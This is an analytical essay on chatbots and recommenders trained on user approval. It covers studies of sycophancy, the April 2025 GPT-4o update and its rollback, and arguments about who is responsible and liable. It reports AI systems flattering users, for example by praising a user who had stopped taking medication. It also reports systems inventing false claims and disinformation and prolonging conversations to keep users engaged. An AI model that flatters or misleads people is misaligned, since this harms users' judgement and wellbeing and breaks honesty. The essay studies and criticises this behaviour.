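The 188.6% figure is Qwen's rise from about 17 misleading posts to about 49 out of 1,024. The increase is real, and it occurred despite instructions to stay truthful. But Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. Llama's sales pitches gained about three false claims per 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The abstract's election figures also combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, so neither model showed both figures.

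When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and false product claims rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, so the choice of simulated audience affected which harms appeared. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which suggests that simulated customers can be a fair guide to what persuades people. They may be a poor guide to what happens after a sale, when a real customer who receives a phone case made of the wrong material can complain or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented facts.

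### Real users

Researchers can study recommender systems in actual use by recording the rankings users see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

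Posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking expressed more anger than posts in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is conventionally a moderate effect. Among political posts the difference was 0.75. The posts it chose were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Yet users said they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so managers who looked only at usage would have thought it was working.

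Engagement was some guide to what people wanted. Across all posts, users slightly preferred the ones the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking failed to match users' preferences mainly on political posts.

Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same time rules out the explanation that people just follow angry accounts. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because one of the feeds had no ranking. Milli and colleagues partly addressed this by re-sorting the roughly 20 posts according to what each person said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same, so asking users what they want is not a complete remedy.

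The audit also covered only a short period in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation. The audit is strong evidence about what Twitter promoted at the time, but much weaker evidence about lasting effects on people.

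The simulations leave open whether real people reward chatbot replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they do. The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

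The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who talked to a flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a critical version, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also called it objective and fair about as often as the other group did. A second experiment, in which 804 people read invented conflicts, had similar results.

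Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They estimated that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do.

This shows that flattery can win better ratings while making people's judgement worse. It does not show that ratings produced the flattery, because the researchers created both versions of the live chatbot with written instructions. Those instructions also weaken the comparison. They told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have been reacting against its harshness, and a balanced adviser might have done better. Finally, people who say they would use a chatbot again may not return to it.

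Some users also notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. People described testing the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, comparing its answers with those of other models, and instructing it to be blunt. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought out its affirmation and said that it helped them. When these users give a thumbs-up, they may be accurately reporting a benefit. People who post about ChatGPT are not typical users, and feeling supported does not prove that someone is better off, but it would be wrong to assume that every reward for warmth is a mistake.

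The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that disapproval from users who dislike flattery does not offset approval from those who enjoy it, because a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can flatter only the second group.

### What developers could have foreseen, and when

An internal Facebook memo from November 2018 linked negative comments to more clicks, so at least one company with a recommender system knew from its own data that engagement could favour hostility. By May 2023, a careful public audit had shown the same kind of problem at Twitter.

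Sharma and colleagues trace the warning about sycophancy in chatbots to a September 2021 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which suggested that training on human approval could produce replies that please evaluators but are wrong. In 2022, Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in models trained with human feedback. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues extended the warning to training on approval, clicks and watch time. They argued that a system could learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it, and that the designers would still be responsible for its safety.

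Until 2023, a developer could reasonably have treated these as hypotheses. That year, Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. The researchers also released their tests. After that, a developer who added users' approval to a training objective had good reason to check for sycophancy first, and could do so with little effort.

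Since 2024, passing standard tests has been a weaker defence for a developer. That year, Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on thumbs-up ratings could harm a small group of users while leaving the usual scores unchanged, and they recommended inspecting conversations from the training data. Their work was public before OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. A simulation doesn't prove that real users will suffer such harm, but it gives a developer enough information to know where to look. A method that Shapira and colleagues published in 2026 makes this easier, because a developer can use it to check whether a reward model favours agreement before training anything on it.

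The size and form of the problem were much harder to predict. Nobody could have worked out just from the weight given to heart reactions that Meta's chatbot would keep saying goodbye, and the same training made Qwen's posts less accurate but Llama's more accurate. Developers who train on approval or engagement can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict every such trait, but it is fair to expect them to test for the known risks, including among small groups of users, and to keep checking after launch.

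## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, decision by decision

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published two reports on what had gone wrong. New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously, about this and related events. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), agrees with the company's account on most points but contradicts it on a few important ones.

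### Combining the changes

OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

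Separate tests could easily miss this. Suppose a frank reply earns 0.06 more total reward than a flattering one, and three planned changes each reduce that advantage by 0.025. If the two replies start out equally likely and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.02, training makes the frank reply appear about 95% of the time with none of the changes and 85% with any one of them. With all three, the flattering reply earns 0.015 more, and the frank reply's share falls to about 32%. Changes to memory and data don't affect the reward this neatly, but the engineer responsible for each change could still have seen only a modest drop in frank replies.

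The engineers could have trained versions of the combined model that each left out one change, though this would have taken some extra time and computing. They could also have penalised disliked replies without rewarding liked ones, since OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This would have reduced the incentive to flatter without removing it, because people also give a thumbs-down to unwelcome truths.

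### Testing the candidates

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, and OpenAI chose the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on some of its users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's reports don't mention return rates, although the second lists "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI's live tests measure.

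This omission matters because OpenAI, in its first report, attributed the failure to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction a heavy weight. But HH also did well on daily return, which a company might easily take as a sign of long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had some reason to doubt that heavier use meant happier users. In autumn 2024 its researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and to follow 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even then a high return rate is poor evidence that the product is good for them.

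None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so a model that harmed its users by pleasing them could pass. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests mostly to track progress, and they could not block a launch.

The people who designed this process had been warned about sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidance on how its models should behave, already said that they should not be sycophantic, as Fortune pointed out that week. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists two public sets of sycophancy tests that the company could have used, one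 from Anthropic and one from the study by Sharma and colleagues. Launching without such a test is the hardest decision in this case to defend.

### The testers' warning and the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". According to its second report, some of these testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

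Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member told the reporters that the team had found HH off, and they describe the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but never recorded it as a formal test result. But if the channel existed before the launch, "slightly off" is a considerable understatement. OpenAI has not published the messages, which would settle the question.

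OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of subjective impressions. It launched because users in the live test liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Managers could instead have run one of the public tests, looked again at the other finalists, or asked the testers to collect examples. In its two reports, OpenAI mentions no deadline that would have ruled out a short delay.

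Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argues that the testers should have a veto, so that if they collectively object, whoever wants to launch has to persuade them. A veto would sometimes delay a good model over a matter of taste. But the delay might last only days, whereas a launch would expose all of ChatGPT's users to a harmful model if the testers were right.

The public still does not know who approved the launch. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name Turley as overseeing the update but do not say who made the final decision, and Georgetown Law lists this among the questions it wants answered. OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company when it called interpreting feedback "ultimately our responsibility", but it did not identify any employee who would have to explain the decision.

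### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Yet on the Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a report of a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

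OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The choice of which version to restore is more questionable. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and told users that its behaviour was "more balanced". GG was more balanced than HH, which OpenAI had launched without a test for sycophancy. But Altman, the chief executive, had already said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. He and other leaders had also received a stream of odd emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood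 them as no person ever had. Restoring an older version would have meant losing some of ChatGPT's recent gains in maths, science and coding, which the company did not want to do.

### How much the thumbs ratings explain

Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) gave a simpler explanation, reporting that the problem "seemed to stem from" the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The ratings probably contributed. OpenAI says they sometimes favour agreeable replies and likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that the teams that examined HH found that the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

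OpenAI combined several changes in the update and has said publicly that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". This is consistent with how much the Sunday night prompt change helped, although a new prompt can suppress behaviour that the old one did not cause.

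GG is also hard to explain by the ratings added in April alone, because it was already sycophantic in March. Users' approval may have shaped it in another way. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article from 2026, OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

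OpenAI's two reports leave it unclear whether training on thumbs ratings was new. The first describes this as normal practice, while the second says that the April update introduced an "additional" reward signal based on the ratings. Mowshowitz and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom he quotes, took the second report to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings as a reward before. OpenAI may have used them in some other way, but neither report explains how.

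To measure how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to publish the weights or compare versions of HH, each with a different change removed. It has done neither. The evidence supports the claim that users' approval was an important cause, but not that it was the only one.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and check more thoroughly whether its models followed the Model Spec. It would explain the known limitations of even small updates and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

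In its second report, OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Mowshowitz considers this the report's main gap and thinks OpenAI should use the ratings only to assess models. He quotes Emmett Shear, who argues that a model that learns to cheat on maths problems produces faulty answers, but one that learns to cheat on user metrics will try to manipulate people. The argument against using ratings as a reward is strong, but using them only for assessment would not have prevented this launch, since OpenAI released HH largely because users in a live test liked it.

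In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. There is better evidence that its later models improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities and began to search conversations for signs of self-harm.

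OpenAI's commercial incentives remained much the same. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo in December. Tangermann takes this to mean pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase could also cover learning from complaints, but it confirms that OpenAI had not given up on user signals.

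OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) suggests that the company has become more willing to look for the cause of an unplanned trait and publish what it finds. It explains how OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company removed a reward signal that favoured these words and filtered them out of its training data. But it had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they started testing that model.

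### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users objected that it soon restored access to GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users were deeply attached to it, and one man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide.

In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings: the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over ChatGPT, some concerning GPT-4o.

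OpenAI went ahead with the removal on that date, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told customers that the model would remain available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

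## Whether responsibility is too widely shared to assign

OpenAI accepted responsibility for the April 2025 update as a company but did not name an employee who would answer for it. There may have been no such person. Some philosophers argue that no one deserves blame for what a learning system does, because no one controls or foresees it. Others worry that so many people contribute to such a system that each can blame someone else.

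### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument from control its usual form. He starts from the idea that it is unjust to blame people for things outside their control. Ordinary machines cause no trouble here, because the manual describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the owner. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that learns in use doesn't fit this arrangement, and Matthias's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

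1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The maker of a machine that goes on learning cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The machine's owner can't either.
4. So when the machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall as the lifts learn, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed all such mistakes in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that as programmers lose control over a machine, its surroundings, including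 its users, gain control.

*No One to Blame* (2026) quotes an AI researcher who imagines a model that has been learning in production for six months and asks, "is the developer still accountable for that, or not?" This case seems very similar to that of a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions and return visits.

Matthias is persuasive about single outputs. Nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen exactly what ChatGPT would tell one user who had stopped taking medication. But sycophancy is a tendency, and a developer can measure how often it occurs before launch. Matthias grants in a footnote that makers can predict these machines statistically, but replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error. That is a good answer to a complaint about one error, such as the executive's wait for the lift, but not to a complaint about how often errors occur. In another footnote, he allows that a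 manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of the dangers.

The second premise also fits some systems much better than others. The lifts keep changing after the engineers have left. HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched, finished training before launch, so the company could test the same model it was about to release. Cursor's coding model is more like the lifts because it can change several times a day, though Cursor still tests each version. The argument is strongest for an assistant that adjusts itself to one person's reactions with no release step.

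### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) described the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in many different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996 and later, with Cooper and other colleagues, to machine learning. Many teams inside one company may work on a system, and they may all be building on another company's model. Together, these people may have had plenty of control and foresight, but each had only a part of it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that tracing harms through reused models is "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

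Causation may be the easier part of assigning responsibility. In the earlier illustration of how OpenAI's changes could combine, a frank reply started with a lead of 0.06 over a flattering one, and each of three changes cut that lead by 0.025. Without any one of them, the frank reply would have stayed 0.01 ahead and appeared about 62% of the time, so each engineer's change was necessary for flattery to win. With a fourth change of the same size, though, each engineer could truthfully have said that flattery would have won without their change.

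In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects this excuse. If it works for one engineer, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other acts not been enough to produce the outcome. Any three of the four changes were enough, but no two were, so all four engineers contributed.

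The people who tested the individual changes may still not be at fault, since each found their own change beneficial. Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Many people helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, but far fewer decided that OpenAI could launch the combined model without testing it for sycophancy.

### What users contribute

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tested whether a contribution can be too small to matter by imagining a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. After all the torturers have pressed, every victim is in agony. No torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together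 cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

A user therefore can't escape blame just because one heart among millions changed nothing. But Parfit's principle includes the condition that the people involved know what their acts do together and believe that enough others will join in. The torturers know this. Someone who taps a heart to be polite usually has no idea that it will train a model, let alone that the model will learn to flatter strangers. Her ignorance excuses her, though the small size of her contribution would not. Users who organised a campaign to make a chatbot abusive would not have that excuse, nor would an engineer who knew that colleagues were adding other rewards for approval and defended one more because its weight was small.

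Even a user who knows about the training has a reasonable defence. When she gives a thumbs-up, she is honestly reporting that she liked a reply, and it was the developer who decided to treat that as a reason to produce more replies like it. Cooper and colleagues warn that when users take part in building a system, companies can shift blame onto the same users the system harms.

A company might say instead that users consented when they accepted its terms, but consent covers only what a person understands. The company could clearly tell users that their actions train the model, but it could not describe traits it doesn't expect, such as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. Even with full notice, a chatbot shaped by millions of other people's ratings may harm a man in a manic episode, and those people can't consent on his behalf.

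### The defence that people got what they chose

Companies reply more confidently that users liked the product and came back to it. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. In OpenAI's live test, users did prefer HH.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even for a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gains an average value $v$ from each item it sees, until it has had enough, and gives up $c$, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a chance $q$ that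 it wants more. There is also a chance $m$, the content's "moreishness", that the item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. The expected results of a visit are:

$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{m}{1-m}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-c}{1-q} - \frac{mc}{1-m}$$

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the part when the user would rather have stopped. With $v = 2$ and $c = 1$, the model gives:

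| Chance of wanting more ($q$) | Moreishness ($m$) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of ten items can be worth ten units to the user or nothing, and the company's record of session lengths is the same in both cases. If the company keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the visit is no longer worth making and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that moreishness is always bad. If $v$ also rises by $0.8m$, the user's benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as moreishness ($m$) goes from 0 to 0.5, and later falls to zero.

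A company can find out which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they meant to stay, offering them breaks to see who leaves, and counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay. So a company that defends itself by citing session length could usually have collected better evidence.

Their model is less helpful for understanding flattery. It assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit and can accurately judge what a visit is worth, so a higher return rate, such as HH had, would normally be a good sign. But Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the chatbot that flattered them, rather than giving in to an impulse they would later regret. If they misjudged the chatbot, their reflective selves misjudged it too, and asking them whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problem.

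A defender of the company can also object that Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. Someone who plans to study Italian every evening and watches football instead may have been wrong in thinking he wanted to study Italian. A company that decides which of his wishes are real is being paternalistic, because it overrides an adult's choice for his own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to act differently. Many of those who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o would agree.

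Paternalism is a serious charge against a company that takes away something people understand and want, but a much weaker one against a company that only declines to train its default model to win approval. Nobody loses freedom if the default is franker and users can still ask for warmth. The company has to set the weights somehow, and no setting is simply what users chose. Often it can ask users what they want. The people in the Twitter audit could say which political posts they wanted, and acting on their answers would hardly be paternalistic.

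Autonomy also depends on knowing what one is choosing. A person who asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound has not chosen encouragement, unlike someone who asks for it. Mill's principle protects choices that affect the chooser, but flattery that makes someone less willing to apologise also harms whoever was owed the apology.

### Choosing the objective is itself an act

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that learning systems create no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technology. This view is easiest to develop from what people did before the system learned anything. Someone chose the signal, someone set its weight and someone approved the launch. Even if a developer can't control each reply, it can decide whether to train the system on users' approval at all.

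Identifying who chose hearts as a signal tells us who should explain themselves, but it doesn't establish that they did anything wrong. Having a child is also a deliberate choice, and parents aren't at fault for making it if the child grows up to rob a bank. The people who chose hearts are at fault only if the choice was a bad one given what they knew or should have known.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person can be responsible without being at fault. He takes up Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener argues that the child's parents are entitled to an account of what happened and what precautions he took, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against. Applying the same test to AI, Kiener finds many responsible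 people, including engineers, testers and sometimes users, whereas Matthias finds none.

This is the best answer available for traits that nobody could have predicted. Meta's researchers may not deserve blame for the goodbyes, but they still owe an explanation, and they published one. An explanation may be all anyone gets, though. By Kiener's account, the driver can meet his duty by briefly saying he did his best, and a company could do much the same in a blog post. If a dozen people each owe part of the explanation, the person harmed may also struggle to get all of it. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility is hard to deal with in practice.

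### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a harm one should have foreseen. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that if a known mechanism causes chatbots to invent legal citations, the failure is better treated as a foreseeable engineering risk than as an accident. By this standard, Matthias's second premise matters much less, because a developer could foresee sycophancy by 2023 without being able to predict any particular sycophantic reply.

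A developer also can't protect itself from blame by skipping evaluations. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged a developer that skipped its evaluations much as they judged one that ignored the results for profit. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people see the two as equally bad, and popular opinion can't settle a moral question. Still, the participants' judgment was reasonable, since skipping a cheap test is often a way of avoiding an unwelcome result.

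It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm a developer must foresee. Every trait was foreseeable if the description is "the chatbot will do something its users don't want", but none was if it is "the chatbot will keep saying goodbye to people who haven't left". *Operational Agency* (2026) takes a very broad view, under which a developer should count as knowing whatever risks its training data reflects, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable when its own trials predicted it. Meta's data did contain a warning in the link between hearts and goodbyes, but large datasets are full of such patterns, and a developer can have the data without noticing them.

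A fairer test is whether a reasonable check would have found the pattern. The answer changes over time. Cooper and colleagues observe that programmers used to excuse certain bugs as inevitable, until better tools made those bugs look careless. Listing the words that most often earn a heart from users takes little work. Staff who have seen a strange trait in one model also have much less excuse for missing it in the next.

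### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". This assigns the cost without settling who was at fault. Users could protect themselves from flattery by checking a chatbot's answers elsewhere, but if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had spent one minute a week on this, it would have taken more than eight million hours every week. OpenAI could have run a public sycophancy test once. Cooper and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend placing liability on those best placed to prevent harm, so that victims don't bear the bad luck.

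The developer won't always be the cheapest avoider. A company that has tuned a model on its own customers' reactions may be better placed, and a programmer can test the code a chatbot writes more easily than anyone else can. If nobody could have predicted a trait, there may be no cheap avoider. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this in a 1972 article by asking who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For a chatbot, that is nearly always the developer, which has the logs and sets the weights. Under this test, developers would sometimes pay for harms that no reasonable care could have prevented, and might hold back useful products as a result.

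The argument also has little to do with blame. A company that earned more from flattery than it paid for the harm could treat the payments as a business expense and change nothing.

### Engineers as scapegoats

Inside a company, all of these arguments can lead people to hold the wrong person responsible. The easiest way to prevent a bad trait may have been for one engineer to lower a weight in a configuration file. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator bears the responsibility for a failure they had little control over. An engineer who set the weight to meet a manager's target for daily users could easily be in that position.

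Asking who foresaw the harm can make responsibility even harder to assign. A written warning proves that the employee who wrote it knew of the risk, so a company that looks for someone to punish gives its staff a reason to write nothing down. It would be unfortunate if OpenAI's testers concluded from the launch of HH that they should not put their concerns in writing.

Refusing to name anyone is no better. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson also criticises leaders who say they "take responsibility" but suffer no consequences.

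His own proposal is to appoint overseers in advance to watch how an organisation makes its decisions and either change the process or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual harm. He wants overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits that these requirements conflict, because people learn the most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there. An AI company would face the same problem, because the people most likely to notice that a new model is too flattering are those who talk to it every day, and they work for the managers who want to launch it.

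## Whether American law treats a recommender's ranking as the platform's own act

A company that chose what its recommender system optimises may never have to defend that choice in an American court, because two legal protections can end a lawsuit before anyone examines the company's records. Section 230 protects online services from claims over what other people post, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a speaker's own expression. Judges disagree about which protection, if either, covers a platform's decision to show one post above another.

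### The two shields

*Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a decision by New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, about a mass shooting, sets out the usual test for Section 230 protection. The defendant must provide an online service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from another party. A platform that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing a post is not protected for that post.

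Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to undo a New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court had held that screening out some offensive posts made Prodigy a publisher, liable for its users' defamatory ones. A service that edited nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty for editing, and many courts apply it at the start of a case to spare the company the cost of litigation.

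For First Amendment protection, a defendant has to show almost the opposite, that the lawsuit targets its own expression. A newspaper's selection of readers' letters counts as its own expression, even though readers wrote the letters. This protection is also less complete, since a newspaper can still lose a libel case.

### How courts saw recommendations before 2024

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, each cover a group of states and don't have to follow one another's rulings. In the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives accused Facebook of giving Hamas a platform. The court ruled for Facebook, 2–1. According to Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*, Judge Christopher Droney wrote for the majority that matching information with people had been part of the internet "since its beginning".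 He saw no reason why a publisher that used an algorithm to do this should stop being a publisher.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point. He imagined an acquaintance who calls an author, says he has read everything she has published, and recommends another writer she would like. The acquaintance is giving his own opinion as well as passing on someone else's work. Katzmann thought Facebook did the same when it told a particular user, in effect, that it expected them to like something. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2020, as SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc* records.

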